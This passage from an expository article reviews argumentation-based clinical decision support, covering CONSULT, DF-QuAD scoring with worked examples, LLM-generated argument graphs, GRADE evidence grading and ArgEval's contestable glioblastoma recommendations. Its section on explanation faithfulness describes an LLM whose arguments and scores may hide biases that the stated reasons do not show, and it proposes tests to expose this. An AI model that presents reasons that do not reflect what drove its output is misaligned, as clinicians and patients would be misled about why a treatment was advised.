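In the second case the software offers both the calcium-channel blocker and the diuretic, which is more permissive than the guideline. NICE recommends the diuretic when a calcium-channel blocker is unsuitable, but the GP has just decided that it is suitable. The cause is visible in the rules, which list the two drugs as alternatives and produce an argument for each. The printed extract of the rules also omits patients who are exactly 55, because one rule covers those under 55 and another covers those over 55. Correcting this would change the recommendation for every later patient of that age.

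The contraindication row in the table matters more because Sassoon and colleagues derived that scheme from a general one that has no critical questions, and they added none. A clinician who knows that the woman has stopped breastfeeding therefore has no ready-made question for raising that objection, and has to correct the patient's facts instead. That works if the clinician can edit the record the software reads.

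The four questions also give clinicians no way to dispute the guideline's claim about a treatment's general effect. A clinician can object that a drug failed in this patient, but not that the evidence fails to show it works at all. The scheme omits dose and timing, which caused many of the partial disagreements among the sepsis clinicians. It leaves cost and patient preference for the GP and patient to discuss.

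The GP who helped build the schemes also checked the case-study results. Sassoon and colleagues accept that this check shows only that the schemes match one expert's reasoning, and they planned a comparison with a panel of GPs.

### Preferences and conflicting guidelines

These schemes came out of CONSULT, a British research project that began in 2017 to help people with chronic conditions manage their treatment together with their clinicians. Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues describe the system's design in *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions*, with blood pressure control after a stroke as the first use. The system combines a database of patient facts with the NICE guideline, rewritten as logical rules. A treatment component finds the drugs that the rules allow and builds an argument for each. A cost component can attack the argument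 for a drug if an equally effective one is cheaper. The researchers chose the grounded extension because safety often comes first in medicine.

With that choice, two arguments that attack each other leave the system with no recommendation. CONSULT deals with this through preference arguments, which attack an attack. In the paper's example, a GP tells a patient, Eric, that his test results indicate an earlier mini-stroke, and Eric replies that he does not feel as if he had one. The two claims attack each other, so neither is accepted. Adding an argument that the GP's claim is stronger cancels Eric's attack, and the GP's claim is accepted.

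Eric and the GP also disagree about treatment, as Eric prefers to change his lifestyle and the GP prefers to prescribe a drug. Opposed preference arguments attack each other too, so the system again cannot choose between them unless someone gives a reason to rank one above the other. The formalism cannot settle whose preference should count, but it requires the GP to state the ranking openly so that Eric can dispute it.

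In *EQRbot*, Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023) later added a chatbot to CONSULT that sends patients explanations of treatment advice on Telegram. Its template treats the advice as an expert's opinion and includes critical questions about the expert, such as whether they are trustworthy and have expertise in the relevant field. Objections can therefore address the source of the advice as well as the treatment.

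When a patient has several conditions, the guideline for one may contradict the guideline for another. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) treats each guideline recommendation as an assumption that software follows unless a conflicting recommendation defeats it. In this method, the patient can rank the recommendations and the clinician can rank the goals of treatment. If one recommendation attacks another that the patient ranks higher, the attack is reversed and the higher-ranked recommendation defeats its attacker. The clinician's ranking then decides between the consistent plans that remain.

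One example uses advice about exercise from guidelines for breast cancer and high blood pressure. Two recommendations favour exercise, one at standard intensity and one at low intensity. A third forbids exercise when body temperature is high, and a fourth advises against high-intensity exercise because it raises blood pressure. The patient has raised blood pressure and a high temperature, and would rather avoid intense exercise. That preference eliminates standard exercise, which leaves low-intensity exercise or no exercise. The clinician's most important goal is to reduce pain, followed by avoiding a rise in blood pressure. Given these priorities, the method selects low-intensity exercise.

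Every step in the example is explicit, so a reader can check it and find a mistake. The paper lists reduced pain and fatigue as effects of the plan without exercise, but under its rules only exercise has these effects. It also omits that this plan avoids raising blood pressure. The conclusion still holds because only low-intensity exercise reduces pain.

A clinician might still object to recommending any exercise to someone with a high temperature, especially since the guideline says such patients "must not" exercise. The method treats "must not" the same as "should not" because the translation into arguments keeps only whether the advice is for or against an action, not how strongly it is worded. The clinician can move the goal of avoiding a higher temperature to the top of the list, and the method then selects the plan without exercise.

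In another, more worrying example from the paper, one recommendation is to give an anti-inflammatory drug to reduce blood clotting, and another is to avoid aspirin because it can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut. The patient already has such bleeding, and aspirin is the only drug available. If the patient insists on medication, the method recommends aspirin. The clinician considers avoiding bleeding more important, but the method uses that judgment only if the patient expresses no preference. Few clinicians would want a patient's preference to override a safety objection automatically. Čyras and Oliveira prove that their method never selects contradictory recommendations, but the selected recommendation may still be unsafe, and they did not test the method with clinicians.

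### Arguments with different strengths

In Dung's framework, a weak objection defeats an argument as completely as a strong one. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) represents degrees of strength. It is a graph of arguments connected by two kinds of link, attack and support. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the software accounts for its supporters and attackers. Developers can choose base scores in several ways, including by the quality of the medical evidence.

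Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, proposed a method called DF-QuAD for computing the final strengths, and Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, extended it to other graphs with attack and support. The software starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose final strength is simply their base score, and works towards the recommendation. For each argument, it first combines the strengths of all the attackers, a₁ to aₙ:

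combined attack A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

It computes the combined support S from the supporters in the same way. Either value is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. The final strength of an argument with base score b is then:

- b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if support is greater than attack;
- b − b × (A − S), if attack is at least as great as support.

Support moves an argument's strength from its base score towards 1, and attack moves it towards 0. How far it moves depends on how much one outweighs the other.

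A recommendation to give a drug might start with a base score of 0.5. The argument that the drug works for this condition supports the recommendation with a strength of 0.8, and the argument that it often causes mild side effects attacks it with a strength of 0.4. These numbers are illustrative. Support exceeds attack by 0.4, so the recommendation's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the software recommends anything that scores at least 0.5, it recommends the drug.

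The clinician now adds a contraindication with a strength of 0.7. The combined attack becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82, slightly more than the support of 0.8. The final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.49, and the software withdraws the recommendation.

The table adds three variations on the same example.

| Arguments against the drug | Combined support | Combined attack | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
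| Side effects only | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Side effects and a contraindication at 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| The same, but with the contraindication at 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| The contraindication at 0.7, with a reply that attacks it at 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Side effects and a contraindication at 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The decision depends heavily on the contraindication's score. The software withdraws the drug at 0.7 and keeps it at 0.6, though few clinicians could say which number is right. Whoever sets the scores therefore has a lot of control over whether an objection succeeds. An interface that shows only "recommended" or "not recommended" would hide how close the result was.

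A reply to the contraindication, such as a test showing that the problem has resolved, restores most of the recommendation's strength. This is a gradual version of reinstatement. The recommendation returns to 0.68 instead of the original 0.70 because the reply reduces the contraindication's strength to 0.07 without removing it.

In the last row, a contraindication at full strength still leaves the drug at 0.40, because the benefits offset part of it. If the recommendation had a base score of 0.7, its final strength would be 0.56, and the software would recommend a drug that the patient must not take. Dung's framework avoids this problem because one unanswered contraindication defeats the treatment. For a severe allergy, developers who use DF-QuAD would need a separate rule that blocks the drug whatever its score.

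Repeating an objection can also distort the result. If someone enters the side-effect objection twice in different words, the formula counts two attackers at 0.4 each, which gives a combined attack of 0.64. The original recommendation then falls from 0.70 to 0.58, although nobody has given a new reason.

### Language models that write the arguments

Somebody had to write CONSULT's rules by hand, and Sassoon and colleagues describe drawing out a GP's knowledge as time-consuming. LLMs can instead turn guidelines, patient notes and medical papers into arguments. In newer systems, an LLM writes the arguments and a solver, a conventional program that follows fixed rules, works out which ones prevail.

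*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early medical example, built with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An LLM acting as generator proposes a treatment, using a scheme much like the one from Sassoon and colleagues. A verifier then goes through the critical questions. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier returns the reason to the generator, which writes a new argument that attacks the old one. This continues until no new arguments appear or the exchange reaches a set limit. A solver then finds the treatments that survive the attacks.

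In one exam question, an 18-year-old woman with migraines and a tremor needs a drug to prevent her headaches. The system proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. It then produced two arguments against valproic acid, one that it can damage the liver and harm a fetus, and another that it can worsen her tremor. That left propranolol and verapamil, and the solver did not choose between them. The graph contains only attacks, so it cannot count in propranolol's favour that it also treats tremor. A QBAF could include this as a supporting argument.

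Hong and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions from each of two medical question sets. With GPT-4, it raised accuracy from 67.8% for direct answers to 83.3% on questions from US licensing exams, and from 72.9% to 81.6% on questions about research abstracts. Both LLMs tested are several generations old, and exam questions have one correct answer, which treatment decisions often lack. The figures are therefore mainly useful as early evidence that the combination could work.

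The paper also proposes that if the solver rejects every treatment, the LLM has made a reasoning error. Hong and colleagues found identifiable errors in 63% of such cases, so this warning sign is useful but often wrong. Because they looked only at these cases, the figure doesn't show how often a wrong treatment survived without a warning, which would be more dangerous for a patient.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general design in which the clinician takes part. The LLM proposes a graph of arguments and the links between them, and a solver evaluates it. Each argument includes a reference to the passage it came from, so a clinician can check for invented or unsupported claims. When someone adds an argument or changes the strength of an existing one, the solver recalculates the whole graph.

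In their example, the software recommends a medication because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the medication treats it effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the recommendation may change to an alternative. The new argument attacks the claim that the medication is effective, which is odd because a physician can agree that a drug works and still consider it unsafe for this patient. An LLM that decides which claim an objection attacks could make the same kind of mistake, so the clinician would have to check that choice as well as the objection's wording.

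Vasileiou and colleagues present a vision and report no experiments. They list open questions, including whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in the graph, and whether doing so takes longer than deciding without the graph. Time is a serious concern in a clinic. A standard GP appointment in the UK lasts ten minutes, and the clinicians and patients whom Sassoon and colleagues consulted already found that too short to make sense of the data and discuss the options.

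### Is the explanation faithful?

Supporters often present this approach as more trustworthy than asking an LLM to explain its own answer, but whether it is depends on which step the explanation covers. The explanation of the solver's step is faithful to the actual reasoning, as Leofante and colleagues require, because the solver computes its output from the graph alone. Anyone with the formula can repeat the calculation. In the worked example, the contraindication fully accounts for the fall from 0.70 to 0.49.

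The LLM's choice of arguments and scores is harder to defend, because it may depend on factors that the arguments don't show. Suppose the LLM favours a drug because the name appears often in its training text. It might write a strong argument about the drug's effectiveness, score it at 0.8, and add a mild objection at 0.4. The solver would correctly compute 0.70 for the recommendation, and the clinician would see only sensible medical reasons. The German antibiotic system had a comparable bias towards the most common treatment in its training data. A well-written argument for each of those recommendations would have made the bias harder to notice.

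Missing arguments are a particular problem because a clinician can only attack the arguments shown or add ones that come to mind. Pointers to source texts help with invented claims, but they don't show why the LLM used one passage and left out another. A verifier may not help much either. ArgMed-Agents used the same LLM, with different instructions, as both generator and verifier, so it could easily miss the same fact in both roles.

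Hong and colleagues tested whether another LLM could predict the system's decision from its explanations, but not whether the explanations were faithful in this sense. Given the record of the reasoning for 100 exam questions, the LLM predicted the decision 91% of the time for ArgMed-Agents with GPT-4, compared with 73% when GPT-4 simply reasoned step by step. No clinicians took part. An unfaithful explanation can also score high, because a reader can predict a decision from reasons that an LLM produced to fit a choice it had already made.

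Developers could test for hidden influences more directly by listing the candidate drugs in a different order, or changing a medically irrelevant detail, and running the case again. If the scores shift while the stated reasons stay the same, something outside the explanation is affecting the result. They could also remove a fact that an argument relies on and check whether the argument disappears.

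An unfaithful choice of arguments may do limited harm to a single patient if the clinician knows the case well. The clinician can check whether the woman is breastfeeding without knowing why the LLM brought it up, and correcting the argument changes the output. The harm is greater across many patients, because the LLM may write the same biased argument again for the next one. CONSULT keeps its rules from one patient to the next, so a correction to them lasts. Dejl and colleagues propose ArgEval, a system intended to make corrections last when an LLM writes the arguments.

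## How does the quality of medical evidence affect the result?

The DF-QuAD example used an illustrative strength of 0.8 for the argument that the drug works, but a real system needs a defensible source for its numbers. Guideline developers provide one by grading the research behind a claim before they recommend a treatment. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

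### How GRADE works

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Certainty is how confident one can be in an estimated treatment effect, and raters call it high, moderate, low or very low. Strength is how firmly a guideline advises an action. Raters judge certainty for each outcome, so for a single drug it may be high for symptom relief and low for rare deaths.

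The starting level for the quality of evidence depends on the type of study. Atkins, Briss and colleagues (2005) set out criteria, revised after a pilot test, in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Quasi-randomised trials, which allocate patients by a predictable method such as date of birth, start at moderate. Any other evidence starts at very low. Raters then move the level down or up.

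| Reason | What raters look for | Change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Study limitations | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies | Down 1 or 2 |
| Inconsistency | Important differences between the studies' results | Down 1 |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcome measures that differ from those in question | Down 1 or 2 |
| Sparse data | Too few data | Down 1 |
| Reporting bias | A high probability that some results are missing | Down 1 |
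| Strong association | An effect too large for other plausible causes to explain | Up 1 or 2 |
| Dose response | An effect that grows with the dose | Up 1 |
| Opposing confounders | Other differences between the groups that would have made the effect look smaller | Up 1 |

One of the pilot's examples compares two classes of antidepressant, SSRIs and the older tricyclics. British national statistics showed 1 death from poisoning per 100,000 patients per year of treatment with SSRIs, and 58 with tricyclics. Because these data are observational, their quality rating starts at low, and a serious limitation lowers it to very low. The group then raised the rating two levels, to moderate, because the difference is so large.

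To reach a recommendation, raters decide which outcomes are critical, rate the overall quality of the evidence on those outcomes, and weigh the benefits against the harms. In the pilot, they then chose one of five recommendations, from "do it" to "don't do it". High-quality evidence can support any of the five. For hormone replacement therapy to prevent heart disease in healthy women after menopause, 11 of 13 raters considered the evidence high quality for every outcome, and nine of the 13 chose "don't do it". The group still did not agree on a final recommendation, because its members valued the benefits and harms differently.

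### How often raters agree

Seventeen people graded 12 such examples independently in the pilot. Atkins and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappas for the individual examples ranged from −0.083 to 0.823, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 0 to 0.82. Kappa was 0.395 across 46 outcomes and only 0.270 for the overall certainty of the evidence in each example.

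Kappa can be low even when raters often agree. It was lowest for hormone replacement therapy, where two raters picked at random would have chosen the same level 72% of the time. Nearly all the ratings were high, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement.

Raters disagreed about the antidepressant example, although they all had the same summary of the evidence. Of the 15 who gave a clear overall level for the quality of the evidence, two chose high, four moderate, five low and four very low. Four raters recommended "do it", two recommended "don't do it", and the rest fell in between.

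After discussing these differences, the group agreed on the certainty of the evidence for all but five of 48 outcomes, often because someone supplied information that the summaries had left out. The most common dispute was about how few data count as sparse. Atkins and colleagues expected better instructions to improve agreement, so raters today may agree more than the 2005 figures suggest. But nearly all the raters in the study had helped develop the method, and people with less experience might have agreed less.

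A grade in a decision support system is therefore partly someone's judgement, and clinicians should be able to contest it like any other argument, which requires seeing the reasons for it. After the pilot, the group added footnotes to its evidence summaries to explain each judgement about study quality, consistency and directness. If a grade reads "moderate, because the trials measured a different outcome", a clinician can dispute that reason, which a score of "0.7" would not show.

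### Preferences between arguments

Software can use a grade as a preference between conflicting arguments, as a weight, or as a filter that keeps weak evidence out.

A preference between arguments is useful when trials disagree. Hunter and Williams (2012), in *Aggregating evidence about the positive and negative effects of treatments*, describe a framework that builds arguments from clinical trials, which may measure several outcomes. Each argument supports the claim that one treatment is superior or equivalent to another. Suppose one trial favours drug A over drug B and another favours B over A. Without a preference, the two arguments attack each other, and the grounded extension contains neither.

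Grades can break this tie. The software could let an attack succeed only if the attacker's evidence is at least as certain as its target's. If the trial that favours A has the higher grade, only the argument for A survives. People can also make this choice themselves. An abstract from ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research, describes software that shows where trials contradict each other. The decision maker then weights the outcomes according to patients' preferences and applies further "meta-rules".

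Preferring the argument with stronger evidence is dangerous when one argument concerns benefit and the other harm. Training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, include a patient with high blood pressure and emphysema, a lung disease. Emphysema is a contraindication for beta-blockers, so it is an argument against prescribing one. If randomised trials support the beta-blocker and only observational studies support the contraindication, the preference rule stops the contraindication from counting against the drug, and the software recommends the beta-blocker.

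In *Linked Argumentation Graphs for Multidisciplinary Decision Support*, Xiao and Greer (2023) criticise an earlier method that removes every attack by a lower-weighted argument on a higher-weighted one. They object that several weak attacks can add up, and that new information may defeat an argument that looks strong now. A developer could address part of this objection by applying preferences only between arguments of the same kind, such as two claims about how well a drug works.

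### Weights

In Xiao and Greer's own system, each argument for or against an option has a weight, and the software ranks the options by their total weights. In the paper's main example, Mary, a fictional 37-year-old with breast cancer, is choosing between chemotherapy and tamoxifen, a hormone treatment. On the clinical arguments, chemotherapy scores 2 and tamoxifen scores 0.

The software then counts the side effects that Mary wants to avoid. She is strongly against hair loss (5 points), moderately against fatigue (3) and slightly against loss of appetite (1). It multiplies each mark by how often patients mentioned the side effect in online reviews. For chemotherapy the rates were 32.3% for hair loss, 33.9% for fatigue and 13.8% for loss of appetite:

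5 × 0.323 + 3 × 0.339 + 1 × 0.138 = 2.77

This reduces chemotherapy's score from 2 to −0.77. The same calculation gives tamoxifen −0.489, so tamoxifen now ranks first.

These weights measure how common each side effect is, but the calculation doesn't account for how certain those figures are. The rates come from 600 patients who chose to post reviews, and Xiao and Greer warn that the sample may be biased. The paper doesn't link the clinical weights to evidence grades either. A small change in Mary's preferences could also change the ranking. Patients mentioned hot flushes in 45.5% of tamoxifen reviews, but Mary gave no mark for them. If she had been even slightly against them, tamoxifen would have fallen to −0.944 and chemotherapy would have ranked first again.

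In an experiment with medical students, groups that used this system scored 9.3 for accuracy over ten cases, compared with 8.4 for groups with a conventional system and 7.1 for groups without recommendations. The systems differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights helped.

### Filters

A filter removes evidence before anyone compares the arguments. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, combine a filter with weights in SCEPTER, a system that searches the medical literature for evidence about a patient. An LLM reads each paper's abstract, extracts its claims, and scores them from 0 to 1 for relevance to the patient and for methodological quality. SCEPTER discards claims that score below 0.2 for relevance or below 0.1 for quality. It doesn't build an argument graph, but the remaining claims could serve as arguments in one.

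SCEPTER also multiplies each quality score by a weight for the study design, based on the evidence hierarchy of the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine:

| Study design | Weight |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 1.00 |
| Systematic review | 0.95 |
| Randomised trial | 0.90 |
| Cohort or other observational study | 0.70 |
| Case-control study | 0.60 |
| Cross-sectional study | 0.55 |
| Description of several similar patients (case series) | 0.40 |
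| Description of one patient (case report) | 0.35 |
| An expert's opinion | 0.25 |
| Design not identified | 0.60 |

The last row shows a weakness. If the LLM fails to identify a paper as expert opinion and leaves it unclassified, the weight of the paper's claim more than doubles. The claim then counts for more than one from a correctly identified cross-sectional study.

SCEPTER then compares the remaining claims and drops any claim if another is at least as good on relevance, quality and support from the wider literature, and better on at least one. In tests on 150 cases from a university counselling service, this reduced an average of 69 claims to seven. A clinician who sees only those seven may not know that the system found and removed evidence for an objection.

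SCEPTER calls a recommendation "strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it, "moderate" if the support is mostly observational, and "weak" if it rests mainly on case reports or opinion. GRADE rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, for good reason. In one of the test cases, an anxious student who slept badly was drinking five cups of coffee a day. The papers linking heavy coffee drinking to anxiety and poor sleep were cross-sectional, so they could not show that coffee was the cause. But drinking less coffee costs nothing and carries little risk, so a psychologist could reasonably recommend it firmly on weak evidence. Two good trials would not justify a strong recommendation for a drug whose harms outweigh its benefits.

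Bâra and Oprea compared the full system with two simpler versions, but neither comparison changed only the design weights, so the results don't show what those weights contributed. Psychologists rated the supporting evidence as adequate, but the paper doesn't report comparing the LLM's study labels or quality scores with human ones.

### Can software assign GRADE levels?

GRADE starts with study design but also considers other factors. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cancer treatment that assigns GRADE levels automatically. Seven LLM agents play members of a hospital cancer team, such as an oncologist, a nurse and a patient advocate, and attach evidence to their opinions. The system rates randomised trials with little bias as high, trials with limitations and robust observational studies as moderate, and other observational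 studies and expert opinions as low or very low.

This is a simplified version of GRADE. The paper describes rating each piece of evidence separately, whereas GRADE raters assess all the evidence on an outcome together. A single trial report cannot show that other trials found something different, or that unfavourable trials went unpublished.

The paper doesn't report whether the automatic grades were right. Twelve experts reviewed the system's output for 50 patients and rated "evidence quality and completeness" 8.7 out of 10, but that score measures how good the evidence looked to them, not whether a "high" grade should have been "moderate". Some of the survey figures are also odd. The paper reports that 87.5% of the experts found the process realistic, but 87.5% of 12 people is 10.5.

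It is also unclear whether a grade would change the recommendation. One formula in the paper bases 20% of a treatment's score on evidence quality, 40% on agreement among the agents, and 40% on clinical fit. The printed algorithm instead selects the treatment with the highest total preference across the agents, a total that does not include evidence quality.

A proper test would give the software the same evidence summaries as experienced human raters and compare the quality levels they assign for each outcome. The human standard should be a consensus after discussion, because the 2005 pilot shows how much individual raters can differ. Researchers should also count overrating and underrating separately. Overrating the evidence for a benefit makes a drug look better than it is, and so does underrating the evidence for a harm.

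### How one downgrade reverses the advice

Developers who want to use GRADE levels as strengths in the DF-QuAD example might set high at 0.9, moderate at 0.7 and low at 0.5. These values are illustrative, like the others in the example. As before, the recommendation has a base score of 0.5, the side effects and the contraindication give a combined attack of 0.82, and the software recommends anything that scores at least 0.5.

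| Evidence that the drug works | Combined support | Final strength | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high-certainty argument | 0.90 | 0.54 | Recommend |
| One moderate-certainty argument | 0.70 | 0.44 | Do not recommend |
| One low-certainty argument | 0.50 | 0.34 | Do not recommend |
| Two low-certainty arguments | 0.75 | 0.47 | Do not recommend |
| Three low-certainty arguments | 0.88 | 0.53 | Recommend |

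If a rater lowers the grade of the evidence from high to moderate, the software stops recommending the drug. Raters often differ by this much. In the antidepressant example, seven raters gave a high grade to the evidence on patients who stopped treatment because of side effects, and ten gave it a moderate grade. If raters were this divided over the evidence for the drug, the recommendation would depend on who graded it.

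The result would also depend on the values the developers assign to the levels of evidence. GRADE ranks the levels but doesn't specify how far apart they are. If the developers had set moderate at 0.84 instead of 0.7, the drug would have scored 0.51 after the downgrade and the advice would have stayed the same. Before release, they could rerun past cases with several plausible sets of values to see which recommendations change. An interface could then warn the clinician when a recommendation depends on the choice of values. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for the Retrieval, Processing and Generation of Knowledge* (Villarroya-Martínez, 2026), a doctoral thesis proposal, lists formal criteria for weighting levels of clinical evidence as still missing.

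The rows with several low-certainty arguments are more troubling. Two low-certainty arguments provide more support than one moderate-certainty argument (0.75 against 0.7), and three are enough to restore the recommendation. DF-QuAD combines supporting arguments using the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, but weak studies are often not independent because they share the same flaw. If healthier patients tend to get the new drug, every observational study that fails to account for this will make the drug look better than it is, so a third such study adds little.

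The problem is worst when the arguments rest on the same trial. Researchers may publish the main results in one paper and a longer follow-up in another, and an LLM given both could generate an argument from each. If the trial was badly run, both arguments are wrong for the same reason. The support should then stay close to 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75.

SCEPTER tries to remove duplicate claims by comparing their wording, so two differently worded claims from one trial can both remain. When it merges claims, it lists all their source papers, and Bâra and Oprea treat a claim with five papers as stronger than a claim with one. The procedure doesn't check whether the five papers report the same trial.

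GRADE largely avoids giving a claim extra weight just because more papers support it, since raters summarize all the evidence on an outcome together and give it one quality rating. Software could similarly allow one argument per outcome, regardless of the number of papers. It could also record which trial each argument comes from and count only the strongest argument from each trial. Both approaches are imperfect because agreement between independent studies with different weaknesses can reasonably increase confidence, but someone should have to argue that the studies are independent.

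### What a grade leaves out

Certainty is different from the size of an effect. In the pilot, 28% of patients on SSRIs and 33% of patients on tricyclics stopped treatment because of side effects. The group agreed that the certainty of this evidence was high, so the argument would get 0.9 in the example, even though the difference is only 5 patients in 100. An argument that a drug prevents half of all deaths would get 0.7 if the certainty of the evidence were moderate.

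Some systems discard the size of a treatment's effect when they record trial results. *An Argument-based Approach to Reasoning with Clinical Knowledge*, by Gorogiannis, Hunter and Williams, uses a breast cancer trial in which 90% of patients were alive and free of disease after chemotherapy plus tamoxifen, compared with 85% after tamoxifen alone. The paper's language for trial results records only that the combination was better. This keeps the reasoning simple, but a patient deciding whether chemotherapy is worth its side effects needs the two percentages.

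Developers could store certainty, size of effect and importance to the patient as separate values, but they would still need a rule for combining them. Multiplying them is risky because a rare but fatal harm could get a tiny score. Showing the three values next to each argument is safer, though it leaves the clinician more work.

Contraindications pose a different problem because the evidence for a serious harm may be weak. Rare harms may not appear in a trial of a few hundred patients, and researchers cannot ethically give people a drug to see whether it harms them. Before discussion, 13 of the 17 raters considered the evidence on poisoning deaths low or very low. The table shows what happens in the example if the drug's benefit has high certainty and the contraindication has low certainty.

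| How the software uses grades | Effect of the contraindication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores them, as in Dung's framework | It defeats the argument for the drug | Drug rejected |
| As a preference | Its attack fails because its grade is lower | Drug recommended |
| As a weight | It lowers the drug's strength from 0.75 to 0.60 | Drug recommended |
| As a filter for moderate certainty or higher | It never enters the graph | Drug recommended |

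GRADE can correct some of these cases by raising the evidence level when an association is very strong, as it did for the poisoning deaths. That doesn't help with a harm that is plausible and severe but poorly studied. For such harms, severity should decide whether an objection blocks the drug, and the grade should appear beside the objection as information. But a system that blocks every drug with a rumoured harm would deprive patients of useful treatments, so clinicians would have to agree in advance on which contraindications can block a drug.

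A trial may also have excluded patients like the one in front of the clinician. Gorogiannis and colleagues let software apply a trial's result to any patient who fits the trial's description. A chemotherapy result therefore applies to a woman with the right type of breast cancer even if she also has severe heart disease, unless the description excludes such patients. If a patient fits the descriptions of two trials with opposite results, the software derives both conclusions and leaves the conflict visible. It doesn't automatically give priority to the trial with the narrower description, because clinicians sometimes have reason to trust the broader one.

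GRADE treats differences between a patient and the trial population as indirectness. A clinician could argue that the trials excluded people with heart disease, and ask the software to lower the certainty for this patient from high to moderate. In the example, that would reduce the recommendation from 0.54 to 0.44 and reverse the advice, while the grade for other patients would stay the same. Every patient differs from the trial population in some way, even if only by living in a different city, so the clinician should also have to say why the difference is likely to matter. For example, heart disease might make chemotherapy more dangerous.

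A clinician's own observations don't fit the GRADE scale, which rates estimates of what a treatment does across a group of patients. When Rachel, the stroke patient in the case study by Sassoon and colleagues, returned with a headache, her GP had no trial to cite. Under the 2005 criteria, the GP's observation would count as "any other evidence" and start with a rating of very low. SCEPTER gives its lowest weight, 0.25, to expert opinion. Either rating would be unfair to the GP, because the headache is a fact about one person.

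Clinicians can still be wrong about what they observe or what caused it. A system could store "she developed a headache" as a patient fact and "the drug caused it" as a separate argument, so that someone can check the fact and challenge the argument.

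## What happens to the recommendation after a clinician objects?

A clinician's objection can change the advice for one patient (local contestability) or for later patients too (global contestability), depending on what the clinician corrects. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval to allow both and tested it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system builds a general graph of arguments for each treatment in advance and reuses it for every patient.

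### How ArgEval reaches a recommendation

ArgEval starts from clinical guidelines, split into short passages. An LLM reads the passages in turn and lists every treatment it finds, grouping variants under a general type. It also records which passages mention each treatment.

An LLM then uses those passages to write arguments for and against each treatment on the list. Every argument gets a base score and a condition for when it applies, written first in words and then as a formal test such as "age is 65 or over". Together, the conditions determine which facts about a patient the system needs. In the versions that worked best, the recommendation itself starts at 0.5.

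All of this happens once. When a patient arrives, an LLM extracts the required facts from the case description. An ordinary program then removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with anything attached to that argument, and computes the treatment's final strength with DF-QuAD.

One test patient is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. He scores 90 out of 100 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well patients manage daily life. In the published example, the graph for surgical removal has two supporting arguments, each with a base score of 0.8. Both drop out because they require that surgeons can remove the tumour safely, which they can't in his case. Two attacking arguments remain. The first, with a score of 0.88, is that a biopsy is preferable when the tumour's location makes removal unsafe. The second, with a score of 0.7,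 is that trials in older patients have not shown longer survival after removal than after biopsy. The combined attack is 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, and the final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964, or about 0.02.

### Which part should the clinician correct?

An oncologist who disagrees with a result like this could object to several parts of the system, and ArgEval lets users change all of them.

| What the clinician corrects | Example | Whose advice can change |
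|---|---|---|
| A patient fact | The description gives the wrong age | This patient's |
| The definition of a fact | The instructions to the LLM don't mention that tumours in the thalamus are unsafe to remove | Later patients whose facts the LLM now extracts differently |
| An argument | A new trial finds that older patients live longer after surgery | Every later patient who meets the argument's condition |
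| A base score | The trials in older patients were weak, so 0.7 is too high | Every later patient who meets the argument's condition |
| A condition | The argument about older patients should start at 75 instead of 65 | Later patients aged 65 to 74 |
| The list of treatments | The list omits a treatment that only the newest guideline mentions | Every later patient who might receive it |

Different corrections can sometimes produce the same result for the current patient. Suppose a younger, fit patient has a tumour close to the motor cortex, and the surgeon is confident of removing it safely. The biopsy argument applies whenever a tumour involves a critical brain structure, so it still has a strength of 0.88 and lowers surgery's score to 0.54, despite two supporting arguments of 0.8 each. The surgeon could raise the score to 0.98 by telling the system that the tumour involves no critical structure,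 but this is false, and the graphs for other treatments may use the same information. A better correction would limit the biopsy argument to cases where removal is unsafe, which also gives 0.98 and helps the next patient with a similar tumour.

Clinicians can easily overlook the treatment list because they see only the options on it. The LLM found 179 entries in the guidelines, and the researchers kept nine. They dropped combinations and anything mentioned in fewer than three of the four guidelines. One guideline dates from 2014, so this rule could easily exclude a recent treatment. Many patients also receive radiotherapy with the drug temozolomide, but the two are scored separately. To contest a recommendation about the combination, someone would first have to add it to the list and build a graph for it.

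### The glioblastoma test

Dejl and colleagues wrote 360 short patient descriptions by combining four ages, three results of a tumour gene test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. Sex should not affect the treatment, so there are only 180 clinically distinct patients. With nine treatments for each description, the test has 3,240 correct answers, each either "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". The answers came from rules that a clinical oncologist helped to shape and then reviewed. The test therefore measures agreement with those rules, not whether patients would do better.

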